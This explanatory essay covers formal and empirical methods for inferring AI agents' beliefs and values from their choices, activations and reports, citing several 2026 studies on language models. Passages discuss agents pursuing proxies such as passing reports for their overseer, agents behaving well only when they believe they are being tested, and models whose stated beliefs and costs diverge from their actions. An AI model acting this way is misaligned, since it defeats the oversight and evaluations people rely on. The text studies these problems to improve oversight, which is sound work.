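An agent grounded in several environments is easier to predict. Suppose the operator plans to keep the server load light and also move every release to a new compiler. So far, both conditions have held for only half of releases. With success rates of 90% and 30% in that half, the smallest possible lead for the full suite is 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 = −0.2. But suppose the agent has also worked in an environment where every release used the new compiler and the load was light 80% of the time, with the same success rates. Only the other 20% of cases there are unknown, so the guaranteed lead is again 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.28.

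Bellot and colleagues' second theorem covers any number of such environments, provided the agent is grounded in each one. For each action, the observer can use whichever environment gives the tightest limit, so adding an environment never makes the bounds looser.

So far the agent has known exactly what would change. The paper's third theorem shows that if the agent learns only that something about the server load will be different, the record places no limit on the preference gap, which can be anywhere from −1 to 1. The agent might believe that some releases succeed with the full suite only under a light load and others only under a heavy one, and that a new scheduler will give every release the wrong load. It might also believe the reverse, and both beliefs can fit any record.

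Between these extremes, the agent and the observer may know how common each situation will be in the new environment, but not what causes the difference. Suppose both know that the load will be light for 90% of releases. The paper's fourth theorem then implies that, when the load is light, the full suite will lead by at least

1 − (2 − 0.72 − 0.56)/0.9 = 0.2,

where 0.72 is the share of all releases that would have a light load and succeed with the full suite, and 0.56 is the share that would have a light load and fail with the scan. If the share with a light load stays at 80%, the guaranteed lead is only 0.1, although the actual lead used to be 0.6, because a different set of releases might now get the light load.

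In the medical example, Bellot and colleagues consider moving the system to older patients, 90% of whom have high blood pressure. The smallest possible leads are about −0.56 for treatment 1 and −1 for treatment 0. Both are negative, so neither treatment can be ruled out here either. Unlike the first theorem, this one doesn't always give the tightest possible bounds, so the system could be predictable even when the formula doesn't show it.

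### Perceived fairness and perceived harm

People may also want to know whether an agent believes its actions are unfair or harmful. Bellot and colleagues use definitions that compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. By their definition, an action is fair to a person if the agent expects the same utility from it as it would if that person had belonged to a different group. The fairness gap is the difference between these two expected utilities.

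Suppose an agent shortlists job applicants, and 70% of those shortlisted from group A go on to do well. A grounded agent knows this figure. But there is no record of how they would have done if they had belonged to group B. The agent could believe that anywhere from 0% to 100% of them would have done well, so its fairness gap can be anywhere from −0.7 to 0.3. In general, the interval runs from −E to 1 − E, where E is the known success rate, so it always has width 1 and contains zero. The observer therefore can't show that the agent sees its decisions as unfair, or that it sees them as close to fair.

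In an appendix, Bellot and colleagues consider a definition of direct discrimination that avoids this kind of counterfactual. It compares the utilities the agent would expect for different groups if someone set an applicant's group from outside and held everything else fixed. The resulting interval depends on more of the record, which they present as an improvement. The improvement is small, because a little algebra shows that this interval also has a width of at least 1 and always contains zero, so under this definition too, the record can't show that an agent believes it is discriminating.

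The results for harm are more useful. The harm of an action d relative to a default action d₀ is the probability, according to the agent's model, that d₀ would succeed in a case where d fails. If E and E₀ are the success rates of d and d₀, the harm lies between

max(0, E₀ − E) and min(E₀, 1 − E).

These limits follow from bounds that Tian and Pearl (2000) derived in *Probabilities of Causation* for questions about what caused what. *Probabilities of Causation: Role of Observational Data* (2022) restates those bounds for experimental data. The formula printed in Bellot and colleagues' paper is different and appears to be a slip, because it bounds the probability that both actions succeed. If both actions always succeeded, that formula would put the harm at 1, but the harm is 0 by the paper's own definition.

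In the medical example before the second drug, treatment 0 works for 40% of patients and treatment 1 for 60%. The harm of treatment 0 relative to treatment 1 is therefore between 0.2 and 0.6. (The table shows that the true figure is 0.4, from patients of types 1 and 2.) If a grounded system gives everyone treatment 0, it must believe that at least one patient in five would recover with treatment 1 but not with treatment 0. The limits are especially tight for an action that nearly always works. If d succeeds 95% of the time, the agent can't believe that d's harm is more than 0.05, whatever the default.

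For the two test servers described earlier, the harm ranges from 0, if the agent believes they always agree, to 0.5, if it believes they always disagree.

### Relaxing the assumptions

Real agents may have slightly wrong beliefs, choose imperfectly or pursue something other than the utility the observer measures. Bellot and colleagues show how to widen the bounds in each case. The table compares the results for the medical example with those for the choice between the full suite and the quick scan.

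| What the observer assumes | Smallest lead for treatment 1 | Smallest lead for treatment 0 | Smallest lead for the full suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded, maximises the observed utility | −0.4 | −0.8 | 0.28 |
| Beliefs off by up to 0.1 | −0.6 | −0.9 | 0.08 |
| Maximises a proxy that agrees with at least 90% of observed successes | −0.64 | −0.82 | −0.35 |
| Maximises a proxy with no known link to the observed utility | −1 | −1 | −1 |

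In the second row, the agent's probability for any event can differ from the real one by up to 0.1 (a total variation distance of at most 0.1). In the worst case, the agent underestimates the full suite's successes by 0.1 and the scan's failures by 0.1, which lowers the guaranteed lead from 0.28 to 0.08. For the medical example, Bellot and colleagues report −0.55 and −0.88 instead of −0.6 and −0.9. They searched for the worst case by drawing random distributions close to the true one. This method can miss the extreme, so an observer who uses it to declare an action impossible may be too confident.

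If the agent notices a difference between two actions only when it exceeds some threshold λ, the observer can be sure of the agent's choice only if the guaranteed lead also exceeds λ. An agent with accurate beliefs and a threshold of 0.1 will still avoid the scan, because the lead of 0.28 is above the threshold. If its beliefs can also be off by 0.1, the observer can no longer be sure that it will avoid the scan.

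### When the agent pursues a proxy

Inferring values depends most on the assumption, made so far, that the observer measures the utility the agent pursues. But training might produce an agent that pursues a proxy, Y*, that correlated with Y during training. In the paper's example, a medical system is supposed to improve a biological marker of a disease but has learned its own concept of recovery.

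Suppose the observer assumes that whenever the marker shows success, there is at least a 90% chance that the system also counts it as a success. The smallest possible leads are then −0.64 and −0.82. Bellot and colleagues conclude that useful bounds are possible in principle if the two utilities are closely enough related. The observer doesn't need to know how the proxy relates to the marker in the new environment, because the bounds allow for every possibility there.

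However, this particular assumption can never rule out an action. If α is the minimum agreement, the smallest lead for d over d* that the formula gives is

α × P(success with d, z) − 1,

which can't be above zero even if α is 1. The assumption says nothing about cases where the observer sees a failure. For all the observer knows, the system counts every one of those failures as a success.

To get a useful bound, the observer has to limit this kind of disagreement too. Suppose the release agent counts at least 90% of observed successes and at most 10% of observed failures as successes. The full suite is then worth at least 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.65 to it, and the scan at most 0.8 × (0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) + 0.2 ≈ 0.50. The observer can again rule out the scan, because the full suite is worth at least 0.15 more.

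Without an assumed link between the proxy and the observed utility, the bounds rule nothing out. The agent's preference gap can be anywhere from −1 to 1, however long the record and however accurate the agent's beliefs. Suppose the release agent wants its overseer to see a passing report. If passing reports and sound releases went together in training, it may have behaved just like an agent that wanted sound releases. The observer would need to know how closely the agent links the two, which is a fact about the agent's values. An observer who already knows something about an agent's values can therefore use these bounds to make predictions, but can't get that knowledge from the bounds themselves.

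### Bounding the values directly

We can also bound an agent's values while leaving part of its world model unknown. The calculation below illustrates this with the ship-or-hold example and does not come from Bellot and colleagues' paper.

The reviewing agent ships 90% of good changes and 30% of faulty ones, and half of all changes are faulty. If the agent knows this fault rate, its ratio L/B lies between 1/7 and 3, because it wouldn't gain by shipping everything it now holds or holding everything it now ships. Now suppose the observer doesn't know what fault rate the agent assumes. Call this assumed rate q. The same two conditions become

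0.9(1 − q)B ≥ 0.3qL and 0.7qL ≥ 0.1(1 − q)B,

and therefore

(1/7) × (1 − q)/q ≤ L/B ≤ 3 × (1 − q)/q.

The unknown fault rate multiplies both ends of the interval by (1 − q)/q, the odds the agent assigns to a change being good.

| What the observer knows about q | Lowest L/B | Highest L/B |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 50% | 1/7 | 3 |
| Between 40% and 60% | 2/21 | 4.5 |
| Between 20% and 80% | 1/28 | 12 |
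| Strictly between 0 and 100% | Any positive number | Any positive number |

If q lies between 20% and 80%, the highest possible ratio is 336 times the lowest, compared with 21 times when the observer knows q. If q is unrestricted, the observer can infer only that the agent wants to ship good changes and doesn't want to ship faulty ones, unless it is indifferent to everything. The observer can't put any limit on how much worse one mistake is than the other.

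The illustration rests on several assumptions:

- The agent maximises expected utility and updates its beliefs by Bayes's rule.
- It may be wrong about how common faults are, but it knows how often good and faulty changes produce the evidence that leads it to ship.
- Its values and its assumed fault rate stay the same throughout the record.
- It cares only about whether a change ships and whether that change is faulty.
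- The observer knows the shipping rates exactly, which means finding out whether the held changes were faulty too.

The bounds depend heavily on the second assumption. The reviewer who trusts the tests too much has a ratio of 20, which is outside even the range from 1/28 to 12. An observer who allows any belief about the tests can't infer the signs of the agent's values either, because an agent that wanted to ship faulty changes and thought a pass was evidence of a fault would also ship on a pass and hold on a fail.

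More data reduces only some of this uncertainty. Earlier, three batches whose fault rates the agent knew narrowed the ratio to between 0.5 and 1.75. Suppose instead that the agent's odds of a good change are wrong by the same unknown factor in every batch, somewhere between 1/4 and 4. The three batches then allow any ratio from 0.125 to 7. Further batches could narrow the original range, but we would still have to divide its lower end by 4 and multiply its upper end by 4.

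### Detecting a wrong belief about fault rates

Records from different batches can sometimes show that the agent isn't grounded. Suppose a fourth batch has a fault rate of 5%, and the agent ships 90% of its good changes and 85% of its faulty ones. If the agent knows the fault rate, its ratio must be between 12.7 and 20.1, which contradicts the range from the other three batches. If it still assumes that half of all changes are faulty, its ratio must be between 0.67 and 1.06, which is consistent with that range. The observer can conclude that the agent either misjudged the fault rate or valued outcomes differently in this batch, but can't tell which from the record alone.

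Economists face the same problem with people. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2024) sets out conditions under which a researcher can tell that doctors, judges or managers make systematic prediction errors, without knowing their preferences or all the information they have, and derives a statistical test. The test still requires assumptions about behaviour, which are among those conditions.

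Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, describe a similar difficulty in research on discrimination. When an employer treats two groups differently, economists usually ask whether the employer dislikes one group or is relying on beliefs about the groups' average abilities. If those beliefs may be false, the employer's decisions and the workers' actual performance are not enough to distinguish dislike from error. An observer who assumed the beliefs were accurate could mistake the effect of a false belief for dislike. In the same way, an observer who assumed the reviewer knew the 5% fault rate would wrongly conclude that it had become far more averse to faults.

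### Which assumptions an observer could check

An observer can test grounding directly by asking the agent to predict the results of its actions, or to bet on them, in the original environment. Some recent work suggests that many systems would do badly. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) says that language-model agents mostly lack a "forward model", which predicts the state an action, such as running a database migration, will lead to before the agent takes it. Developers can supply one by prompting the language model to simulate the outcome or by training a separate model to predict it. Training a model for causal structure doesn't guarantee that it will learn any. The paper reports that an earlier version of its own causal model learned an empty causal graph in every run.

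Such agents may still be grounded in Bellot and colleagues' sense, which requires only that an agent behave as if it had an accurate model. An agent can learn from experience which action works without predicting what each one does, but an observer then has less reason to expect sensible behaviour once the environment changes. On their conference poster, Bellot and colleagues list three kinds of evidence that would justify ascribing a world model to an agent. Two are the kinds of competence that the theorems on recovering world models require, and the third is rational preferences between interventions. An observer could test for each, at least roughly, but the tests require many of the experiments that the bounds were supposed to avoid.

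An agent may also be competent in only part of its environment. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that general agents are typically near-optimal only at particular points that matter for their decisions, such as bottlenecks they must pass through. It proves that if an agent isn't reliably competent at a given set of goals, an observer can recover a model that accounts for the agent's policy but differs from the real environment. The paper therefore proposes certifying which parts of a recovered model the observer can trust. So before assuming that the release agent is grounded, the observer should test its predictions for both kinds of check and both levels of load, not only for the combination it uses most.

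Even an agent with accurate information may not act on it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studied agents in a small grid world and found that task-relevant information could remain available inside the agent while it acted poorly. An observer who found that information might wrongly conclude that the agent was pursuing a different goal. The observer can check for this in the original environment by comparing the agent's choices with the best ones, which also gives an estimate of the threshold λ. The threshold may differ after the environment changes.

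The theorems assume unlimited data, but an observer can estimate how much a finite sample matters. With 100 trials each of the full suite and the quick scan, the standard error of the guaranteed lead is about 0.07, so a lead of 0.28 is fairly safe and a lead of 0.08 is not. The theorems also assume that causes run in one direction, without feedback. That may be acceptable for a single choice of how to check a release, but less so for an agent whose releases affect the next day's server load. Some systems also don't simply maximise expected utility. Developers might train an agent never to take certain harmful actions whatever the benefit, and the bounds could then wrongly predict that it will take one.

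An observer who can't verify these conditions could assign probabilities to the possible world models. Bellot and colleagues compare their work with a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and others that does this to estimate the probability of harm. This approach would give narrower answers, but those answers would depend on the observer's initial probabilities, whereas Bellot and colleagues' bounds hold for every model that fits.

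The link between the observed utility and the one the agent pursues is the hardest assumption to check. If a release agent that knows the servers will always be lightly loaded still chooses the quick scan, the observer learns that at least one assumption was wrong. The agent may have false beliefs, choose carelessly or want something other than sound releases. If it chooses the full suite, it passes the test, but so would an agent that wanted passing reports and expected the full suite to produce more of them.

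Bellot and colleagues leave out another source of evidence, the system's own statements. An observer could ask a language model which action it would take after a given intervention, and treat an answer that the bounds exclude as a warning. They caution that the model's answers may not match its behaviour.

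## Measuring beliefs and values in language models

Language models are in some ways easy to study with these methods. An observer can give a model the same decision hundreds of times in fresh conversations, state the odds in the prompt, and ask it directly what it believes. If the model's weights are public, the observer can also inspect its activations, the numbers its network computes as it processes text. In 2026, several groups used this access to estimate the beliefs and values behind real models' choices.

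### Choices alone

Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, fitted beliefs, utilities and a measure of consistency to choices by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both models date from 2024, so the study is more useful for what it shows about the method than for its numbers. In one task, the model chose which of two to four insurance claims most deserved investigation. The possible outcomes were that neither, one or both of two investigators agreed. In the other, the model chose among gambles on urns, some of which held an unclear mix of balls.

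The fitted model is the Boltzmann formula applied to expected utility:

P(r) ∝ exp(α × Σₖ ψᵣ(k) v(k)).

Here ψᵣ(k) is the agent's probability that option r leads to outcome k, and v(k) is the utility of that outcome, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The sensitivity α is 0 for an agent that chooses at random and grows as the agent picks the best option more reliably.

Here too, a change in beliefs can offset a change in utilities. Suppose an agent gives a claim a 30% chance of convincing neither investigator, 40% of convincing one and 30% of convincing both, and values these outcomes at 0, 0.5 and 1. The claim is then worth 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.5 to the agent. An agent with chances of 20%, 40% and 40% that values the middle outcome at only 0.25 also gets 0.5. Other claims can help distinguish the two agents, but only if the observer assumes that the same rule produces an agent's beliefs about every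 claim.

Helzner tested the method on simulated agents whose parameters were known. It recovered α well, but its estimates of beliefs and utilities were vague.

Gambles with stated probabilities should help an observer infer a system's utilities, because the utilities are the only unknowns that affect the gambles' value. Helzner proves that with enough varied gambles of this kind and unlimited choices, an observer can recover the utilities exactly. But in the simulations, replacing 25 of 50 ordinary choices with ones that had stated probabilities narrowed the interval for the utilities by only 0.8%.

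A short calculation suggests why. The median simulated agent had an α of 1. Given a choice between the middle outcome for certain and an even chance of the best and the worst, such an agent takes the middle outcome half the time if it values it at 0.5, and 57% of the time if it values it at 0.8. Telling these valuations apart takes nearly 200 choices. An agent with an α of 20 and the higher valuation would take the middle outcome more than 99% of the time, so a handful of choices would be enough. The 0.8% therefore applies to fairly erratic agents and to gambles that Helzner had not designed to reveal utilities, and better-designed gambles might reveal much more.

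The fits to the two real models used no stated probabilities. Even the contents of the urns entered the fits only through the model's own written assessment of each gamble, which Helzner converted into 32 numbers. The observer couldn't have recovered the beliefs from any amount of data, because thirty options give at most 29 independent comparisons of value, and the rule linking descriptions to beliefs had 64 unknown weights in the insurance task and 96 in the urn task.

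Helzner found that GPT-4o became less sensitive to expected utility at higher sampling temperatures, which make a model's output more random. In the urn task, this sensitivity, α, fell from about 110 to 52. Claude showed no clear trend, but the study could reliably detect only slopes of about 36 or more per unit of temperature in the insurance task, where GPT-4o's slope was about 25. The two models may therefore respond to temperature in the same way.

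The urns also show how a preference can be mistaken for a belief. Many people avoid a gamble because they don't know its odds. If a language model did the same, this method could explain its choices by attributing them to pessimistic beliefs about the urns with unknown odds. Helzner warns that the fit can't distinguish an aversion to unknown odds from distorted beliefs or noise.

### Allowing for mistakes

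In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) reduced uncertainty about the models' beliefs by telling them how their environment worked. Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B played three games against a scripted partner, and the prompt disclosed the partner's rule. In the public goods game, each player decides how many of 10 tokens to contribute to a shared benefit. In the collective-risk game, both players may lose money if their contributions fall short of a threshold. In the common-pool game, they draw on a shared stock that can collapse. Choices also affect an environmental score, which is never converted into money.

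The assumed utility function, up to scale, is

U = θₘ[(1 − θₐ)X + θₐY] − θ_eq|X − Y| + θ_env E,

where X is the model's own money, Y the partner's and E the environmental score. The altruism parameter θₐ is the partner's share of the weight on money. The other three weights add up to 1 in absolute size. A further five parameters describe how decisions can depart from maximising U:

- how reliably the model picks the action with the higher value;
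- how much it discounts later rounds;
- how often it plans only one round ahead;
- how strongly it tends to repeat or avoid its last action;
- how often it chooses completely at random.

Allowing for mistakes can change the inferred preferences a good deal. Suppose each token contributed returns 0.4 to the player, a net loss of 0.6, and gives the partner 0.8. A player who cares only about the two players' money should contribute everything if θₐ, the weight on the partner's money, is above 3/7, or 43%, and nothing if it is below. Suppose the player contributes nothing in 90% of rounds and random amounts in the rest. An observer who assumes perfect maximisation must conclude that the player is indifferent, with θₐ at exactly 3/7. An observer who allows for a random choice in about one round in nine can put θₐ anywhere from 0 to 43%.

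Abels and colleagues estimate all the parameters together, so that uncertainty about mistakes carries over into the preference estimates. They tested the fitted model on game scenarios left out of the fitting. It predicted choices better than a version that fitted preferences but assumed near-perfect planning, and better than one that fitted mistakes but fixed the preferences at what the prompt had told the language model to care about. Fitting both preferences and mistakes therefore improves prediction, but this doesn't show that the model separates them correctly. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that joint fitting does not establish a unique separation.

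The same limit applies to *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), which fits a seven-parameter model of changing beliefs and action biases to players' behaviour in a game where they gather samples and then draw a conclusion. The model reproduces this behaviour, so it is sufficient to explain it, but the fit doesn't rule out other explanations.

More troublingly, the preferences that Abels and colleagues inferred depended on the setting. Besides the games, they gave the models 15 tests of preferences, ten established and five new, with tasks such as dividing money between oneself and another person. With no instructions about what to value, all three models weighted the other person's money about as much as their own and put a high weight on the environment. In the games, altruism was close to zero and the environmental weights were much lower. The difference persisted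 in the final round, where there is no future to plan for, so poor planning can't be the whole explanation.

The estimated values differed between instructions broadly as expected, but estimates for the same instruction varied between games. For models instructed to care only about the environment, θ_env should have been 1, but the average estimate was 0.88 in the public goods game, 0.99 in the collective-risk game and 0.42 in the common-pool game. Several methods for narrowing down an agent's values compare its choices across environments and assume that its values stay the same. For these models, either that assumption fails or the utility function leaves out something they respond to.

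The estimates were still useful for prediction. Parameters fitted in one game usually predicted the model's choices in another, without adjustment, at least as accurately as assuming the model would follow its instructions perfectly.

### Asking the model what it believes

In the games, the prompt gave the models nearly everything they needed to know. In medical diagnosis, the patient's condition is hidden, so the observer needs to measure what the model believes about it. The simplest way is to ask the model, but its answer may have little to do with the belief behind its choice. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, devised two tests of whether the stated belief could be the one behind the choice. Neither test requires knowing the model's utilities, provided that these depend only on the action and the patient's condition.

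The first test checks whether the model's choices carry information about the hidden state that its reported belief leaves out. Suppose the reviewing agent reports a 20% chance of a fault for each of 100 changes, then ships 60 and holds 40. If the reports include all the agent's information about faults, the shipped and held changes should be faulty at about the same rate. If 3 of the 60 shipped changes and 17 of the 40 held changes turn out to be faulty, the agent was acting on information it didn't report.

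An agent that reports and acts at random would pass this test, so the second test requires choices to shift consistently with reported beliefs. As the reported chance of disease rises, the model should move towards actions that are relatively better if the patient is ill. Yamin and colleagues prove that if reports and choices pass both tests, some nearly rational agent could hold the reported beliefs and behave in the same way. More reports and choices of this kind can't establish anything stronger.

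Researchers applied the tests to several families of language models in four medical settings. They asked each model for its belief and its decision in separate conversations so that one answer would not influence the other. The models' choices revealed information that their stated beliefs left out, but the discrepancy was small for the strongest models.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, used models' reported beliefs to estimate their values. They tested GPT-5 Thinking at high and minimal reasoning effort, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on cases of heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. For each patient, the model gave a probability of illness and, separately, either diagnosed the patient as ill or well or deferred the decision. The researchers then estimated how heavily the model weighed a missed illness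 and a deferral relative to a false alarm.

Let p be the probability that a patient is ill, and let a false alarm count as a loss of 1. Calling the patient ill then has an expected loss of 1 − p. Calling the patient well has an expected loss of p times the loss from a missed illness, and deferring has a fixed loss. Suppose a model calls patients well when p is below 12.5%, defers when p is between 12.5% and 50%, and calls them ill when p is above 50%. At 50%, deferring and calling the patient ill have the same expected loss, so deferring has a loss of 0.5. At 12.5%, deferring and calling the patient well have the same expected loss, so a missed illness has a loss of 0.5/0.125 = 4.

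The estimate of the model's values depends on how accurately it reports its beliefs. If the model reports 12.5% while acting on a belief of 25%, the observer will infer that it assigns a loss of 4 to a missed illness, when the true figure is 2. The researchers varied how they asked for probabilities and added noise to the answers, and their results did not change significantly. The wording of the question is therefore less likely to explain the results, but the estimate would still be wrong if the model consistently understated its beliefs.

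Yamin and colleagues found that the models' choices were fairly, though not completely, consistent with a single set of costs for different errors. All the models had trouble describing the costs their choices implied and adopting different costs given in the prompt. The costs estimated from the models' choices described those choices substantially better than the costs the models stated, so an auditor who asked such a model how it weighs errors would often get the wrong answer.

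Researchers may be able to train models to follow the utilities they are given more faithfully. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) states the utilities in the prompt, in varied wording, and trains the model to combine them with its existing beliefs without changing those beliefs. If this succeeds, a model's choices would be a better guide to the utilities it has been given, but the training would help less with inferring what the model pursues when it is given none.

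### Reading beliefs from activations

An observer with access to a model's activations can look there for the model's beliefs instead of asking the model. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some fact about the environment from the activations. If the probe succeeds on new cases, the activations contain information about that fact.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) used probes to test whether a model's mistakes make sense given what it believes. The model, gpt-oss-20b, had to move through a grid to a goal, and it received a text map of the whole grid before each move. A probe reconstructed the map cell by cell from the model's activations, and the researchers checked whether each move lay on a shortest path in the reconstructed map.

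The reconstruction got roughly 70% of cells right. It usually placed the agent and the goal within two cells of their true positions but missed many walls. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the reconstructed map, including 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that inaccurate internal maps explain a substantial share of the failures, which would otherwise look like a lack of interest in the goal.

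The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Averaged over the same grid sizes, 86.9% of the moves were optimal on the real map, so the real map predicted the model's behaviour better than the reconstructed map did. If the reconstructed map accurately recorded the beliefs behind the moves, it should have predicted those moves at least as well. Also, because there are only four possible moves, the model's mistake will sometimes be optimal on an inaccurate map by chance. In the mazes, where the model made the most mistakes, the reconstructed map accounted for 37.4% of them, while choosing a move at random would account for 25%.

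Arghal and colleagues suggest that their method lost information by choosing only the most likely position for the agent and the goal. When they allowed up to ten candidate positions, the reconstructed maps accounted for more of the agent's moves than the real map did. But adding candidates also makes it easier for any move to count as optimal.

Arghal and colleagues also put a useless key in some grids. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves in those grids were towards the key. An observer could infer that the model values keys, or that it wrongly believes it will need one. The researchers suspect that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games, which is consistent with either explanation.

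### The belief-action gap

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* adds an estimate of values. The researchers recorded 200 runs of gpt-oss-20b, with 3,194 decisions, in a 9-by-9 grid where the model had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. Probes estimated the model's beliefs about its position, the key and the door. To estimate its values, the researchers assumed that each move depends only on the value of the state it leads to:

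P(a | s) ∝ exp(g(next state)),

where g is a weighted sum of the model's activations in that state. They chose the weights that made the model's actual moves most probable. This is inverse reinforcement learning that looks one step ahead.

They then split the model's regret into two parts. The belief-action gap is what the model loses by not taking the best action given its decoded belief. The value of information is what even that best action loses because the belief is uncertain. For example, a reviewer for whom L and B are both 1 might ship a change after a failed test, when the chance of a fault is 7/11. With perfect knowledge it would have held every faulty change, so its expected regret is 7/11. Holding would have been worth 0 and shipping is worth −3/11, so the belief-action gap is 3/11 and the remaining 4/11 is the value of information.

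The researchers measured these quantities for moves that they forced the model to make at once and for moves it made after reasoning.

| Average over all decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of information | 0.214 | 0.314 |

The gap fell by more than 40%. The researchers conclude that reasoning made the model's moves more consistent with its beliefs, even though the beliefs became less precise. In states the probe had not been trained on, it placed the model within one cell of its true position 95.5% of the time before reasoning and 60.8% of the time after.

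But the whole grid was in the prompt, so the model had little reason to be uncertain about where it was. The uncertainty after reasoning may instead come from the probe, perhaps because the activations just before a move contain more information about the move than about the map. A less precise probe would shrink the gap even if the model stayed the same. If a probe estimated the reviewer's belief in a fault at 1/2 instead of 7/11, shipping and holding would look equally good. The gap would fall from 3/11 to 0, and the value of information would rise from 4/11 to 1/2, even though the reviewer's beliefs and actions had not changed. In the table, the rise in the value of information offsets half of the fall in the gap. In states that the probes had not been trained on, total regret fell only slightly, from 0.700 to 0.670.

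The estimated values are also weak evidence because, in new states, they predicted 29.2% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers fitted separate values for the two conditions, so the gaps of 0.467 and 0.268 aren't quite on the same scale.

As a control, the researchers fitted the same kind of value function to the moves of a shortest-path planner instead of the model's, in a related grid with four rooms. Accuracy on new cases rose from 45.4% to 96.0%. The method can therefore recover values from activations when the moves follow a simple ranking of states, but the model's moves mostly did not follow a ranking that the method could find.

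An observer might have done better by assuming that reaching the goal was the model's only objective. When the researchers interrupted the model's reasoning and asked for a move, it named one on a shortest path 76.7% of the time. This is a looser standard than predicting the exact move, because more than one move can lie on a shortest path, but the difference is large.

### Whether the decoded belief drives the choice

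A probe can show that information is present in a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers can change the information and see whether the choice changes. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* reports tests of this kind on the activations just before the model answers. A probe could predict fairly well from these activations how decided the model was. Yet pushing the activations in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move only 3.6% of the time, no more often than a random push of the same size. Replacing the activations of the last 12 words or word fragments with those from another decision produced that decision's move in 20.8% of cases at best.

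Changes to the written reasoning had a much larger effect. When the researchers added a sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct, the model always switched if its confidence in its eventual move had been below 70%. It switched in 62.5% of cases even when its confidence had been at least 95%. Adding a neutral sentence changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases.

Arghal and colleagues had similar trouble with their maps. When they edited the activations to put the agent or the goal somewhere else, the model's moves changed only if they edited every layer at once. So far, the probes have shown only that the information is present. Neither study rules out that the decoded beliefs matter, since the model may store the same information in several places and use a copy that the edit didn't change.

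In three cases where the model walked into a wall, it correctly answered, when asked directly, that the way was blocked. The researchers also asked the model six questions about the current state at successive points in its reasoning. Its preferred move changed 682 times, but in only 14 of those cases did any answer change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. False beliefs about these six facts therefore can't explain most of the changes. However, the researchers asked each question in a separate run, so the model may have worked out an answer that it had not used when choosing its move.

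These grid experiments hid nothing from the model, while the medical studies had a hidden state but used only the model's answers. An experiment that decoded beliefs about a hidden state would bear more directly on inferring values under partial observation. Arghal and colleagues tried to set one up by covering most of the grid in fog that cleared as the agent moved. They gave up because gpt-oss-20b, and even GPT-5.1-Thinking, performed badly, backtracking needlessly and heading for dead ends they had already seen. The models' reasoning rarely mentioned their earlier moves. An observer who assumed the models planned competently would have had to conclude that they valued reaching dead ends or believed those paths continued. More capable models may make the experiment practical.

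## When the agent may believe it is being tested

The language models in these experiments made their decisions in tests, and some models can tell when they are being tested. Whether a situation is a test is therefore another hidden state. An agent forms a belief about it from clues in the prompt and the environment, and that belief can affect what the agent does. An observer who wants to predict how a system will behave in real use has to consider whether the system believed it was being tested.

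### Two explanations for the same conduct

Suppose an observer tests the reviewing agent in a copy of the company's systems, where nothing the agent ships reaches a user. The agent receives a change that has an even chance of being faulty. Whatever the agent does with the change, at least two hypotheses about its values explain the choice.

| Conduct in the test | One hypothesis | Another hypothesis |
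|---|---|---|
| Holds the change | It dislikes all faults, and would also hold in real use | It dislikes faults only in tests, and would ship in real use |
| Ships the change | It doesn't mind faults, and would also ship in real use | It dislikes only real faults, and would hold in real use |

Good conduct can make the agent look safer than it is, and bad conduct can make it look more dangerous.

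Let t be the probability the agent assigns to being in a test. Suppose shipping a good change is worth 1 to it either way, while shipping a faulty one loses L_test in a test and L_real in real use. The agent then acts as if its loss from a fault were

L = t × L_test + (1 − t) × L_real.

With an even chance of a fault, the agent ships the change if this L is below 1. An agent with L_test = 4 and L_real = 0 holds whenever t is above 1/4, so a moderate suspicion that it is being tested is enough to make it behave well. An agent with L_test = 0 and L_real = 4 ships whenever t is above 3/4, although it would hold if it knew the change was real.

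An observer who assumes that L_test and L_real are equal can infer the agent's values directly from its choices in the test. This is again Savage's assumption that the value of an outcome doesn't depend on the state, and here there is an obvious reason to doubt it.

In principle, the observer could measure both losses by changing the agent's belief. If the agent acts as if L were 3.6 when t is 0.9 and 2 when t is 0.5, then L_test is 4 and L_real is 0. But the observer has to know t, and an agent in a test may not believe an assurance that the situation is real. If t never falls below 0.95, the estimate of L_real is also very sensitive to small measurement errors. The same agent acts as if L were 3.8 at t = 0.95 and 3.96 at t = 0.99. An observer who measured 3.9 instead of 3.8 would put L_real at about 2.5 instead of 0.

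### Santos-Grueiro's theorem

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states the problem in a general form. It uses four definitions.

- An evaluation regime, E, is a finite test procedure. It shows the observer only a finite set of histories, H_E.
- A hypothesis, θ, specifies how the agent behaves in every possible history, including ones outside the test. A reward function, a ranking of outcomes or a set of rules could each supply one.
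- A signal, z, is anything the agent can observe that is correlated with the regime. An agent is "evaluation-aware" if its policy π(a | h, z) depends on such a signal.
- Two hypotheses are indistinguishable under E if they give every possible test record the same probability.

An agent can be evaluation-aware in this sense without understanding that it is in a test. An agent that merely does worse on unfamiliar kinds of prompt qualifies, because its behaviour varies with something that differs between tests and real use.

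The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The observer sees behaviour only on the histories in H_E.
- The possible policies include some that depend on z.
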